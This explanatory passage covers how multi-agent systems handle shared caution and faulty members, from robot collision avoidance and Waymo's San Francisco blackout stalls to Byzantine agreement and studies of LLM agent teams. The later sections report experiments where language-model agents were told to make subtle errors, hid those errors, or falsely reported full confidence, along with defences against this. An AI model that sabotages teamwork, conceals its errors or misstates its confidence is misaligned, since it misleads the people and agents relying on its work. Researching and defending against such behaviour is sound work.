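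They applied this to pairs of people in a driving simulator who had to swap lanes within a short distance. When a faster car came from behind, the slower driver usually let it pass, and the program learned to give the slower car more responsibility. When both cars started level and at the same speed, sometimes one driver yielded and sometimes the other, and the program learned to split responsibility equally, whatever the cars' positions.

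That average can be misleading, because a robot that relies on an equal split makes half of the change while its partner may make all of it or none. The program in *Learning Probabilistic Responsibility Allocations for Multi-Agent Interactions* (Remy, Chang and Leung, 2026) therefore learns a probability distribution over possible splits, and the paper reports that it predicts behaviour well on recordings of real traffic. A robot could use such a distribution to leave extra room when its partner has a substantial chance of doing nothing.

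Robots that learn from people how much of the avoiding to do can also copy people's bad habits. A program that learns to give way to faster cars coming from behind will reward drivers who push past.

### Partners that don't do their share

*How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance* (2026) reports experiments at two sites in which robots contributed significantly more to avoiding collisions than people did. At one site, people on average moved towards a more direct collision. The paper suggests they found the small robot there easier to ignore than the massive one at the other site. This lack of cooperation may explain why planners that assume people will cooperate did little or no better than other planners.

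*Responsibility and Engagement* (2025) proposes a way to measure each party's share of the work of avoiding a collision in such encounters. If one party steps aside and the other does nothing, the first gets 100%. If neither reacts, they collide and both get zero. A high score doesn't always mean the work was divided properly. Someone who has to jump out of the way of a robot approaching from behind also scores 100%, although the robot should have avoided them.

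Sometimes a robot does too little to avoid another because it can't do more. *Capability-Aware Heterogeneous Control Barrier Functions for Decentralized Multi-Robot Safe Navigation* (2026) divides the work according to what each robot can physically do. Suppose two robots need a combined acceleration of 1 m/s² away from each other, and the heavy one can supply at most 0.3 m/s² and the light one 0.9 m/s². The heavy robot must then supply between 10% and 30% of the total. If the light robot could supply only 0.6 m/s², no split would work, and the robots would have had to act earlier.

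Another option is to make one robot in each pair responsible for the whole constraint. *Auction-Based Responsibility Allocation for Scalable Decentralized Safety Filters* (2025) uses an auction to ensure that at least one robot is responsible. This avoids duplicated work, but if the chosen robot is faulty, neither robot would prevent the collision. The chosen robot also has to estimate what the other will do. In *Combinatorial Safety-Critical Coordination of Multi-Agent Systems via Mixed-Integer Responsibility Allocation* (2026), the safety proof holds only if that estimate is never more favourable than the other robot's actual behaviour.

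When designers divide a constraint among agents, they can leave out those they know they can't control, such as pedestrians. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Safety Critical Control among Uncontrollable Agents Using Reconstructed Control Barrier Functions*, point out that dividing a constraint fails if one agent never receives its part. In their method, the controllable robots estimate everyone's position and motion, then correct their own constraints so that their actions alone are enough to satisfy the whole constraint. At least one robot must be able to observe each pedestrian, and the robots must share their estimates over a network that connects them.

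A robot may instead have to judge from another robot's behaviour whether that robot is cooperating. In an earlier method, *Rate-Tunable Control Barrier Functions* (2023), a robot gives each neighbour a trust score between −1 and 1. The score depends on how the neighbour's motion compares with the least the robot needs from it and with the direction the robot expected it to take. The robot then adjusts $\alpha$ according to the score. In the example with 4 m to spare, cutting $\alpha$ from 0.5 to 0.25 would lower the permitted approach speed from 2 to 1 m/s.

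Such a score takes time to become reliable, especially in poor visibility. In the head-on example, a working partner changes its velocity by 0.5 m/s, while a faulty one doesn't change its velocity at all. If each velocity measurement has a standard deviation of 0.05 m/s, one measurement is enough to tell them apart. If fog increases the standard deviation to 0.25 m/s, the robot needs to average about four measurements to be fairly sure. At ten measurements a second, that takes 0.4 seconds, and the robots would touch after 0.75 seconds.

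A robot that waits for this evidence before doing more than half the work may not have enough time to do the rest. In fog it would do better to start with a larger share, such as 70%, and reduce it once the other robot has clearly begun to turn. Robots that avoid every collision can still block one another, as happened occasionally in the simulations in *Contingency Model-based Control (CMC) for Communicationless Cooperative Collision Avoidance in Robot Swarms* (2025).

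## What happens when every agent turns cautious at once?

When two robots block each other in a corridor, somebody can usually move one by hand. But on the afternoon of December 20, 2025, a power cut in San Francisco gave hundreds of driverless taxis the same reason to be cautious. Some stopped in front of buses, fire engines and an ambulance.

### The power cut

A fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of the city, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo, which runs the taxis, had programmed them to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where all drivers stop and then take turns. But sometimes a car first asks a remote employee to confirm that it is safe to cross, and waits for the answer.

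Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so the four-way-stop rule often worked. The requests for confirmation caused the trouble. Waymo (2026) told the state's Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., and that they had no notable problems in the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above their usual level. Replies took longer, and some cars waited at dark junctions until they received one. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. and began parking its cars or calling them back to depots.

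Fortune (2025) reported that some cars stopped before the junction with their hazard lights on, while others stopped in the middle of it, forcing other drivers to swerve around them.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives the city's account. An ambulance set out at 5:14 p.m. and came upon a stationary Waymo car. Emergency staff called the company's hotline at 5:28 and again at 5:55 to ask when its field team would arrive. The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Another Waymo car blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building near Grant Avenue, although other firefighters had already reached the scene. Seven incidents involved blocked public transport vehicles, one of which was delayed by 41 minutes.

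Dispatchers called the hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on those calls, mostly on hold. One employee was on the line for 53 minutes. According to SFCTA, the county transport authority, Waymo said at a city hearing in March 2026 that the surge in requests from its cars had also slowed the hotline, which delayed the people trying to clear the road.

The backlog can't explain everything. At 2:20 p.m., more than two hours before the surge, the first fire crew at the substation had to move a Waymo car that was in the way. Most reports to the city came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended the service, but a suspended taxi is still on the street and may have to cross several dark junctions to reach the depot.

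### How many cars stopped?

Waymo logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area. The car later drove on by itself in over 96% of them, and somebody had to retrieve it in the rest.

SFCTA's summary of the hearing mentions over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that figure counts stops, not cars. There were 829 cars in the area, so each stopped about twice on average. Waymo's percentage implies at most 63 manual retrievals. SFMTA rounds this to "as many as 64", SFCTA gives "at least 63", and ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* reports that officials put the number at more than 60.

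The magazine Fast Company later investigated Waymo using hundreds of pages of documents from three cities. A summary by the Ukrainian site GSMinfo gives nearly 1,600 stops and about 60 retrievals, and attributes both figures to the public hearings. The numbers match, probably because they all come from Waymo's own logs, so the match does not independently confirm them.

The logs also don't measure how badly the cars obstructed the city. The state's definition covers stops in which a car cannot proceed without outside help, but Waymo says it can't always establish afterwards whether help was necessary. Its total may so include cars that were just in a traffic jam, and the retrievals include cars parked out of the way. But a three-minute stop counts the same as a 40-minute one, and Waymo declined at the hearing to disclose how long its cars had blocked traffic.

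The city's own count is 42 incidents at identifiable places, compared with six on the previous Saturday. That is surely too low, because staff had more urgent work than filling in reports. The number of stops that seriously obstructed someone is probably between 42 and 1,593, a range too wide to be much use for planning.

### Why a backlog forms

Suppose 800 cars each request help every 20 minutes. That makes 40 requests a minute, and the staff can answer 80, so nearly every car gets an answer at once. Then the lights go out, and each car requests help every five minutes. Now 160 requests arrive each minute, and the backlog grows by 80 requests a minute.

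The backlog can't grow at that rate for long, because a waiting car sends no new requests. If each car sends its next request five minutes after getting an answer, the backlog levels off at about 400 cars. The other 400 then send 80 requests a minute, which is all the staff can handle. At any moment half the fleet is standing still, and each answer takes five minutes to arrive.

Stationary cars also make the junctions harder for the cars still moving. If those moving cars start requesting help every two minutes, the staff can keep only 160 cars moving, and the other 640 wait eight minutes for each answer.

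The manager had hired enough people for twice the normal load, which seemed more than sufficient. When 800 cars run into difficulties independently, they make fairly close to 40 requests a minute and almost never more than 70. But the manager had planned only for chance variation, and the power cut affects all the cars together, so their requests are no longer independent.

Doubling the staff would nearly clear the backlog in this example, but the extra people would have little to do on most days. Preventing the requests is cheaper. When 30 cars send requests about the same dark junction, the first answer contains most of what the other 29 need. If software marked the whole district as blacked out and this prevented three-quarters of the requests, they would fall back to 40 a minute. Taking half the cars off the road would also help if it happened early, because a car already waiting in a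 junction for an answer can't easily leave.

Waymo made changes of this kind. It can now mark a region as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests, and a sudden rise in requests about dark signals triggers an internal alert. The company wrote that it had set up the confirmation checks "out of an abundance of caution" in its early days and was adapting them to its current scale. Each car is now somewhat less cautious at a dark signal. This seems reasonable given how many signals the cars crossed that day, though Waymo has not published how often the remote staff told a car not to go.

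### The stoppages that followed

The fix addressed power cuts, but the next problems had other causes. After the fireworks on July 4, 2026, heavy traffic stranded dozens of Waymo cars in the Presidio, a park in the north of the city. Some ran out of power and had to be towed, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026) reports that at one corner a line of robotaxis waited behind a disabled one instead of driving around it. Waiting behind a stopped car is normally sensible because the car usually moves again. Waymo blamed "extreme traffic congestion".

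On November 18, 2026, a storm flooded streets in San Francisco, and Waymo paused its service at about 11 a.m. The company had already reduced the number of cars on the road because of the forecast, but at least five still stopped in flooded streets, according to the mayor's count in Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco* (2026). Remote staff needed half an hour to move one of them into the right-hand lane. It is unclear how many of the five stopped as a precaution and how many the water disabled.

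The right level of caution in a flood is hard to set. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) notes that Waymo had recalled nearly 4,000 cars in May after one drove into a flooded road in San Antonio. A car that stops at floodwater is safer for its passenger, but it may block the only shallow lane.

A larger disaster could be much worse. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) that after such a response to a blackout, regulators should demand proof that the cars can handle an earthquake. A commentary from Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, considers a power cut that also takes down all wireless communications. Remote staff could not help then, because the cars could not reach them.

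### The freezing robot

A robot can also stop without waiting for anyone's permission. In *Unfreezing the Robot*, Trautman and Krause (2010) described the *freezing robot problem*, in which a robot in a crowd predicts where everybody might walk, finds that every path could lead to a collision, and stops or makes pointless detours.

Uncertainty is part of the cause. A robot can predict quite well where a pedestrian will be in half a second, but in three seconds that person could be anywhere in a circle a couple of metres wide. In a crowd, these circles overlap until no clear floor is left.

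More accurate predictions would shrink the circles, but Trautman and Krause argue that this isn't enough. Suppose a robot 60 cm wide meets two people side by side in a corridor 2 m wide. Each person takes up 60 cm, which leaves 80 cm free, split into three gaps of about 27 cm. If both people keep walking straight, the robot can't fit through any gap, however precisely it predicts their paths. In reality, each person would move towards the wall and leave 80 cm in the middle. A program that predicts people's paths as if the robot weren't there never finds this route.

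Their remedy is to predict all the paths together, including the robot's own. The program starts with where each person seems to be heading, then gives a low probability to any combination in which two paths come too close. In the more probable combinations, everyone gives way a little. The robot follows its own path from the most probable one.

In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* (2013), Trautman, Ma and colleagues later tested an extended version with a real robot in a university cafeteria. Over 488 runs, in crowds of up to about one person per square metre, the robot did about as well as when a human steered it remotely. A planner that did not expect cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. So expecting others to make room improved safety as well as saving time. A robot that suddenly stops or swerves in a dense crowd is a hazard because the people behind it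 have already planned around its movement.

The remedy fails if the others don't make room. In one of the navigation experiments described earlier, people moved towards a more direct collision with a small robot. Poor visibility makes this worse, since people can't step aside for a robot they can't see. A robot in fog therefore has more reason to freeze and less reason to rely on the remedy. It can still start moving slowly towards the gap, where it is easiest to notice, and go through only if the gap opens. A car that edges forward at a dark junction gives other drivers the same kind of signal.

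### Why slowing down works on the internet

Computers send data over the internet in small packets. If packets reach a router (a device that passes them on) faster than it can forward them, it holds them in a queue, and when the queue is full it discards the rest. A sender that immediately resends lost packets adds to the traffic, so the router discards even more. In October 1986, the data rate between Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and the University of California at Berkeley, about 400 yards apart, fell from 32,000 bits a second to 40.

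Van Jacobson, an engineer at the laboratory, reported this in *Congestion Avoidance and Control* (1988) and described a remedy that most internet traffic still uses in some form. A sender treats a lost packet as a sign of congestion, so it halves the amount of data it has in transit and then adds about one packet per round trip until the next loss.

Suppose ten senders share a link that can carry 100 packets per round trip, and each sends 12. The link discards 20. All ten senders halve their rate to six, which ends the congestion. They then speed up gradually, and four round trips later each sends ten, which exactly fills the link. The senders don't need to contact each other, because each can detect the congestion from lost packets.

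But a sender that ignores the rule benefits. If one of the ten keeps sending 12 packets, the other nine cut back and then recover to only about 9.8 each. The more senders copy it, the less the others' restraint achieves, and if all ten do, a sixth of the packets are lost every round. Varian's model predicts this free riding when safety depends on total effort. Floyd and Fall (1999) warned of it in *Promoting the Use of End-to-End Congestion Control in the Internet* and proposed that routers identify such senders during congestion and restrict them.

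Even here, simultaneous caution wastes capacity, because 40% of the link is idle just after all ten senders halve their rate. Floyd and Jacobson (1993) proposed in *Random Early Detection Gateways for Congestion Avoidance* that routers discard a few packets at random before the queue is full. Some senders then slow down earlier than others, and their combined rate varies less.

### Why disconnecting fails on the power grid

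Solar panels feed the grid through *inverters*, devices that convert the panels' output to alternating current. An inverter's software can disconnect it when the voltage or frequency leaves a set range. This is a good precaution for a single inverter, because abnormal voltage can damage equipment, and a solar panel still feeding power into a line can endanger the crew repairing it.

On August 16, 2016, the Blue Cut wildfire in Southern California caused a series of short circuits on high-voltage lines. Protective equipment cleared each one within a fraction of a second, but after one of them, solar plants stopped supplying nearly 1,200 megawatts, about as much as a large nuclear reactor produces. In *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017), NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, attributed about 700 megawatts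 of the loss to inverters that had misread a brief voltage distortion as a steep fall in frequency, when the real frequency had hardly changed. Most of the other inverters had stopped their output because the voltage was low.

A grid needs supply to match demand at every moment. When inverters disconnect, the frequency falls for everyone still connected, and if it falls far enough, more equipment disconnects to protect itself. The grid survived in 2016, but each inverter that disconnected as a precaution moved it closer to the low frequency the inverters were guarding against.

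An IEEE standard from 2003 required this kind of behaviour. Small generators had to disconnect quickly when voltage or frequency was abnormal, which did no harm while there were few of them. The 2018 revision and a 2022 standard for large plants instead require inverters to stay connected through disturbances up to a specified size and length. Beyond those limits, an inverter may still disconnect to protect itself.

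Germany found a similar problem before it caused a blackout. Its rules had required small solar systems to disconnect when the grid's frequency, normally 50 hertz, rose above 50.2. By 2011 there were so many of these systems that a slight excess of power could have disconnected as much generation as several large power stations provide, all at once. The government had many older systems reset to disconnect at different frequencies, which spreads out the response much as random packet losses do.

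Waymo's confirmation checks have a similar history to the 2003 standard. The company chose them for a small fleet, and they became a problem because the fleet grew, although no individual car had become less safe. For this reason, SFMTA wants emergency planning requirements to grow with the number of cars.

### Which precautions help the others?

These cases differ in what happens to the condition that triggered a precaution when every agent takes that precaution at once. When all senders slow down, the queue at the router shrinks. But when all inverters disconnect, the frequency moves further from normal, and when all taxis wait for confirmation, the staff have more requests to answer and the junctions are harder to cross.

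The same action can help or hinder others, depending on when and where an agent takes it. A taxi that parks at the kerb before the streets fill up leaves more room for an ambulance, while one that stops in the junction takes room away. Designers usually choose a fallback state for one car at a time, but the kerb may not have enough space if 200 cars try to park there at once.

A precaution that relieves the shared system mostly benefits other agents, so each agent has an incentive to leave it to them. Getting enough agents to take the precaution requires a common rule, a signal that reaches everyone, and a way to deal with agents that ignore the rule. The agents don't otherwise have to communicate or be equally cautious, as long as enough of them respond.

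When a precaution protects the agent but burdens the rest of the system, a designer who tests one car or one inverter at a time will tend to choose too much of it. Such precautions need an upper limit, like the size of disturbance that an inverter must stay connected through, and thresholds that differ enough to keep all the agents from reaching them together. They also need somebody who can observe the whole system. A taxi at a dark junction can't detect that 400 others are waiting for the same staff, but the company's operations centre can, and it can start withdrawing cars before the backlog forms.

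Waymo did this before the next storm, pausing its Bay Area service at 4 a.m. on November 23 after several days of talks with the city, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). With its cars off the streets, none could block an intersection, but anyone who had counted on one had to find another way to travel. That was a modest problem in a week when the mayor was urging people to stay home. It would be much bigger in a city where most people had given up their cars. Stanford CIS says emergency plans should allow for mass dependence on automated vehicles.

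A single company can coordinate only its own fleet. San Francisco expects several more companies to operate there, and if each sends its cars to the nearest free kerb when the lights go out, they may all choose the same streets. SFMTA therefore asks companies to consult the city on their emergency plans and to test those plans in joint exercises, some on real roads.

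## How can a team of AI agents work with faulty members?

A joint emergency plan works only if the agents following it act on the same information. Suppose two robots are carrying a pane of glass, and a dispatch program tells both to go or to stop. Either order is fine if both follow it, but if one sets off while the other stands still, the glass breaks.

Any of the three may be faulty. A member that goes silent is fairly easy to handle, because the others can notice and carry on without it. A *Byzantine agent* is much harder, because it may behave in any way, including sending different messages to different agents. The name comes from a story in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982). Generals of a Byzantine army surround a city and must agree, using only messengers, whether to attack or retreat, although some of them may be traitors.

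### Why three agents can't withstand one faulty member

The robots need a rule that makes all working robots do the same thing and, if the dispatcher works, do what it ordered. Since a faulty dispatcher may send different robots different orders, the robots tell each other what they received.

Suppose the working dispatcher orders both robots to go, but the second robot is faulty and claims it was told to stop. The first robot has received "go" from the dispatcher and "stop" from the second robot. The dispatcher is working, so the first robot must go.

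Now suppose both robots work and the dispatcher is faulty. It orders the first robot to go and the second to stop, and each robot truthfully reports its order. The first robot again receives "go" from the dispatcher and "stop" from its partner. It can't tell this case from the previous one, so it must go here too. By the same reasoning, the second robot must obey its order to stop, whatever its partner reports. The glass breaks because one robot goes while the other stops.

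Lamport and colleagues warn that informal arguments about such problems often go wrong, but they cite a rigorous proof of this one.

Adding a fourth agent solves the problem. If three robots carry the glass, each can pass on its order to the other two and then follow the majority of the three orders. When one robot passes on a false order, each working robot still has two correct orders out of three. When the dispatcher is faulty and sends "go", "go" and "stop", all three robots pass on their orders correctly, so they have the same three orders and follow the same majority. If the dispatcher sends a robot nothing, the robot counts that as "stop".

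In general, agreement requires at least $3f+1$ agents to withstand $f$ Byzantine ones, so seven agents can withstand two but six can't. If six could, three agents could each simulate two of the six, and a single faulty agent would control only two simulated ones. The three could then withstand one faulty member, which is impossible.

The protection also requires a lot of communication. Four agents send nine messages to agree on one order, while seven agents using the extended method send 156. Lamport and colleagues show that the same limit on faulty members applies to approximate agreement, where the generals only have to attack within ten minutes of one another.

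If messages carry signatures that nobody can forge, the working agents can agree however many of the others are faulty. Without signatures, one robot can misreport the dispatcher's order to another. If the dispatcher signs its orders, a robot can pass on only an order that the dispatcher really sent. Two conflicting signed orders prove that the dispatcher is faulty. Once the robots have exchanged these orders, both have the same two and can apply the same fallback, such as stopping.

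But they may agree on something false. If the dispatcher relies on a camera that fog has blinded, every robot may carry out the same dangerous order. Lamport and colleagues note that these methods ensure only that all working processors use the same input.

Even agents that work correctly can receive different inputs. Lamport and colleagues give the example of two processors that read a clock while it is changing, so that one gets the old time and the other gets the new time. Similarly, two software agents can read different versions of a file while a third is editing it.

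The methods also assume that messages arrive and that an agent can detect when one is missing. On a bad radio link, a robot can't tell whether the dispatcher sent nothing or the message got lost. Designers therefore have to count broken links among the faults they plan for, so the team can tolerate fewer faulty agents.

### Training agents with partners that fail

These rules cover how agents agree on an order, but not how they carry a pane of glass when one robot's arm fails. Agents can learn that through *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards and gradually favours the actions that earn more. In the multi-agent version, several agents learn together, often for a shared reward. If an agent's partners all work properly during training, it may learn to rely on them too much. For example, a robot might learn to let go of a crate at the moment its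 partner usually has a grip.

*Robust multi-agent reinforcement learning* exposes agents to failures during training. For example, designers can replace one agent's actions with those of an adversary that has learned to minimize the team's reward, so that the other agents learn which actions still work when a teammate fails.

Agents can also learn to be too careful. An agent that prepares for every partner to turn against it will do most things alone, which defeats the purpose of a team. *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) criticises earlier methods for this, since an attacker is unlikely to control every agent. In its method, each agent estimates which partners are faulty, updates that estimate as it observes their behaviour, and chooses its actions accordingly.

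Suppose a robot initially assigns a 10% probability to its partner being faulty. A working partner grips the crate on time in 90% of attempts, and a faulty one in 30%. One missed grip raises that probability to 44%, and a second raises it to 84%.

Lifting the crate together earns 10 points if the partner works and loses 20 if it is faulty. Dragging it alone earns 4. Lifting together is therefore better only while the robot puts the chance that its partner is faulty below 20%, and a single missed grip is enough to make it work alone. Two successful grips would then lower its estimate to 8%, but a robot that works alone may never observe them. It needs a harmless way to test its partner, such as lifting an empty crate together.

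Li and colleagues prove that, in the long run, their method does at least as well against the worst possible adversary as one that never updates its beliefs. That guarantee may not help if the first missed grip drops the crate on someone. They report that their method outperformed earlier ones by large margins in a simple matrix game, a foraging game and the battle game StarCraft II. They model a single adversary that is faulty for the whole episode, so handling a partner that works for an hour and then breaks down would require extending the method.

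*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-UAV Data Harvesting Under Variable Team Sizes* (2026) describes an experiment with such mid-task breakdowns in teams of drones that learned to collect data, although the faulty drones only dropped out. Some drones trained in teams of varying size, while others also experienced failures during training. Drones trained with a failure probability of 0.0005 later took longer to finish than those trained without failures, while drones trained with a probability of 0.002 came closer to matching them. More practice with failures therefore did not consistently help, and varying the team size was enough for the drones to keep performing well after losing a member.

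When one member fails, the others may need to change in different ways. *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes battles in which one unit stopped moving and took no further action. The badly damaged units fell back while healthier ones held the front line, and the team still won. If every unit had retreated, none would have protected the damaged ones, which illustrates why equal caution can be a mistake. These are selected examples, so they can't show how often the paper's method succeeds.

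### How the structure of a team limits the damage

A language-model agent rarely just stops. More often it produces something that looks right and isn't, and the next agent builds on it. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, measured how far such mistakes spread in teams with three kinds of structure:

- In a linear team, work passes in one direction, for example from an analyst to a coder to a tester.
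- In a flat team, the agents discuss the work as equals.
- In a hierarchical team, one agent supervises others that also talk among themselves, like a judge with two debaters.

Huang and colleagues tested two systems of each kind, built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, on programming, maths, translation and text evaluation. Each team had one faulty agent, and the other agents did not know about it. They either rewrote the faulty agent's instructions so that it would make subtle errors, or inserted errors into its messages.

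Average performance fell by 5.5% in the hierarchical teams, 10.5% in the flat ones and 23.7% in the linear ones. This is probably because the supervising agent receives several versions of an answer and can compare them, while an agent in a chain receives only one. The ranking was the same for both models and both ways of introducing errors, which makes it more convincing. But there were only two systems of each kind, so the difference may partly reflect their roles and instructions. For instance, the faulty member wrote the code in both linear systems.

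The drop in performance also depended on the task. It was 22.6% in programming but only 4.7% in translation, where a slightly wrong word does less harm than a wrong line of code. Inserted errors sometimes improved the results, by up to 12.1% in the debate system.

A more capable faulty agent can be more dangerous. GPT-3.5 agents told to make errors often drifted back to doing the work properly when others corrected them. GPT-4o followed the harmful instructions better and hid its errors, and performance fell by 18.2%, compared with 11.4% for GPT-3.5.

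Huang and colleagues also tested two defences together, instructing every agent to challenge the messages it received and adding an inspector to review and correct messages. In the two more vulnerable systems they tested, the combination recovered up to 96.4% of the lost performance.

### Replacing a faulty member

Correcting messages doesn't help when an agent has crashed and sends none. *MA-Mesh* (Lee, Kim and Woo, 2026) describes a "self-healing" team that can also replace its members. A peer checks each agent's output against the requirements of its role and returns any output that doesn't meet them. If the agent keeps failing or doesn't answer in time, another program replaces it with a new agent.

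They tested this with GPT-4.1-mini on software development, tool use and science questions, while deliberately causing faults. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed in the test that involved building programs with graphical interfaces. EvoMAC is a team system with no dedicated defence against such faults.

| Fault | Self-healing team | Huang and colleagues' defence | EvoMAC |
|---|---|---|---|
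| None | 75.3% | 68.1% | 72.8% |
| Agents shut down at random | 71.1% | 4.5% | 48.0% |
| Corrupted instructions | 65.3% | 19.3% | 52.2% |
| Corrupted outputs | 67.9% | 47.4% | 63.7% |
| All three | 65.7% | 1.6% | 24.4% |

The comparison slightly favours the new method, because Huang and colleagues designed their defence to correct messages, not to restart agents. Corrupted outputs are closer to the problem it was designed for, and on those the self-healing team leads EvoMAC by only about four points.

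When all three faults occurred, the reviewers identified 90% of the affected agents. This figure doesn't count false alarms, so a reviewer that flagged every agent would score 100%. Replacing an agent unnecessarily wastes time and may discard good work.

Replacement works well here because the faults affected individual copies of the model, so a new copy with intact instructions doesn't have them. But if the model itself misunderstands a task, a new copy probably will too, and so may the reviewer.

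### Did seven agents really withstand six malicious ones?

*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that teams of seven language-model agents often stayed reliable with six malicious members, above the classical limit of two. If the paper had shown this for Byzantine agents, careful members would need far less help from one another.

But the "malicious" agents in their first experiment were copies of GPT-3.5-turbo with ordinary instructions to be helpful, and the honest agent was the stronger GPT-4o-mini. The agents answered ten maths questions and ten safety questions, which Zheng and colleagues had chosen because weaker models often get them wrong.

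In the maths test with every agent connected to every other, 44 of the agents' 70 initial answers (62.86%) were correct. At most ten of these came from the honest agent, so the six "malicious" agents got most of their answers right, at least 34 out of 60, before any discussion. The team then got nine of the ten questions right. On the safety questions, its score ranged from 10% to 90%, depending on how the agents were connected.

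In another, harder experiment, the six weaker agents, this time copies of Llama 3, started with wrong answers to every question, yet the team reached the right answer each time. The team succeeded by weighting each answer according to the model's confidence, which a program estimated from patterns of activity inside the model. This is useful for teams whose owner can inspect every model, but an outsider's agent could supply a false confidence score.

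Neither result contradicts Lamport and colleagues. Their bound applies to what a team can guarantee against every possible behaviour of its faulty members, and a team can do well against one kind of weak model without that guarantee. The tasks also differ, because an agent can solve a maths problem by itself and ignore six wrong answers, but a robot can't work out by reasoning whether the dispatcher told its partner to go or stop.

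A team with six malicious members out of seven also has only one honest member, so no two honest members can disagree. Lamport and colleagues call the agreement problem vacuous in such cases. The experiments tested whether the team found the right answer, which the bound doesn't cover.

### When a faulty member claims to be certain

In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an agent lies about its confidence. They built teams of four strong agents, two weak ones and one adversary that gave bad answers and reported complete certainty. On 100 maths problems, teams using Zheng and colleagues' confidence method reached a correct majority only 35% to 43% of the time, depending on the network. About 80% of the strong agents' initial answers were correct, so talking to the others made them much worse.

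Lee, Yun and colleagues propose a method in which each agent ignores the confidence that other agents report and scores their answers itself. It discards up to three answers that score lower than its own, revises its answer using the rest, and repeats this six times. With this method, the teams reached a correct majority on 79% to 80% of the problems.

They also tested four copies of a much newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, working with three adversaries on math competition problems. The team got 10% of the answers right with the confidence method and 93.3% with the new method. Three adversaries out of seven is more than the classical limit, but these agents could check the answers, and the method doesn't guarantee that they will all agree.

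Before the discussion, however, each copy of GPT-5.6 Sol had answered every problem correctly, so ignoring the three adversaries would have been the best defence. The new method limits the damage adversaries do, but this test gives no reason to consult them. The method also requires many more calls to a language model. A team of seven makes 91 calls per question, compared with one for a single agent.

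The method depends on the agents' ability to recognise a good answer. An overconfident weak agent may discard correct answers and keep its own. Lee, Yun and colleagues tested only one kind of adversary, in teams of seven or nine. A cleverer adversary might write wrong answers that score well.

### What voting can't fix

If agents can't check one another's answers, they can vote. Suppose three agents each get a yes-or-no question wrong 10% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is wrong only if at least two of them are, which happens 2.8% of the time:

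$$3 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.9 + 0.1^3 = 0.028$$

Now suppose that in 5% of cases a common-cause failure makes all the agents wrong, for example because they read the same faulty document. Each agent is still wrong 10% of the time overall, but the majority is now wrong 5.8% of the time. Adding more agents makes it less likely that separate errors will produce a wrong majority, but it doesn't reduce the 5% of cases in which all the agents fail together.

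| Agents voting | Majority wrong, independent errors | Majority wrong, shared fault in 5% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 5.1% |
| 7 | 0.3% | 5.0% |

Agents can share a fault even if they run on different models. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, point out that such agents often share instructions, sources and training data. If an earlier agent passes a wrong document to all the voting agents, adding more voters doesn't help.

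In a November 2026 study, three models read saved web pages and listed the official hazard warnings for nine chemicals, such as nicotine and acetone. Each model read each page ten times, and the team kept every warning that at least two models reported. An answer counted as correct only if the whole list matched the official record.

| | Failures, chemicals with one warning | Failures, chemicals with several warnings |
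|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 20 | 0 of 70 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 of 18 | 7 of 69 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0 of 20 | 30 of 70 |
| Majority vote | 0 of 20 | 1 of 70 |

The vote corrected 36 of the 37 individual failures but did slightly worse than GPT-5-mini alone. A designer who already knows which model is best may gain nothing by adding two worse ones, so voting is more useful when nobody knows this in advance.

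The vote failed once, when a broken connection cut off the call to Gemini. Both remaining models then had to report a warning for the team to keep it, and Qwen omitted one. A voting system therefore needs a sensible rule for missing members, and designers should test that rule as thoroughly as they test the agents.

The program that counts the votes can also fail, and adding more agents can't correct that. Tunctürk and colleagues used the models' separate results to estimate that the vote would fail in 3.6% to 6.2% of cases if the counting program were nearly perfect. If that program failed in 5% of cases, the vote would fail in 8.3% to 10.8%, about as often as Gemini alone.

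The study is too small to settle how often models fail together. If their errors were independent, Gemini and Qwen should have failed on the same run about three times, but they never did. This is only weak evidence in favor of voting. All of Gemini's failures involved one chemical and all of Qwen's involved three others, and with seven chemicals such a separation is more likely than not to occur by chance. Calling a model ten times on the same page gives much less information than calling it on ten different pages.

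### Verify, discount or withhold

Designers can build several responses to a possibly faulty colleague into an agent, and the most reliable is to verify the colleague's work before using it. A coding agent that runs the tests itself doesn't have to judge whether the other agent is honest, careless or broken, and it doesn't need most of the team to be working correctly. But it must be able to recognise an error, and checking everything may take longer than doing the work alone.

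An agent that can't verify a claim can discount it, giving more weight to claims from colleagues that have been right before. This works against a consistently unreliable colleague, but less well against one that behaves perfectly for a month and then sends a harmful instruction, because its good record gives that instruction extra weight.

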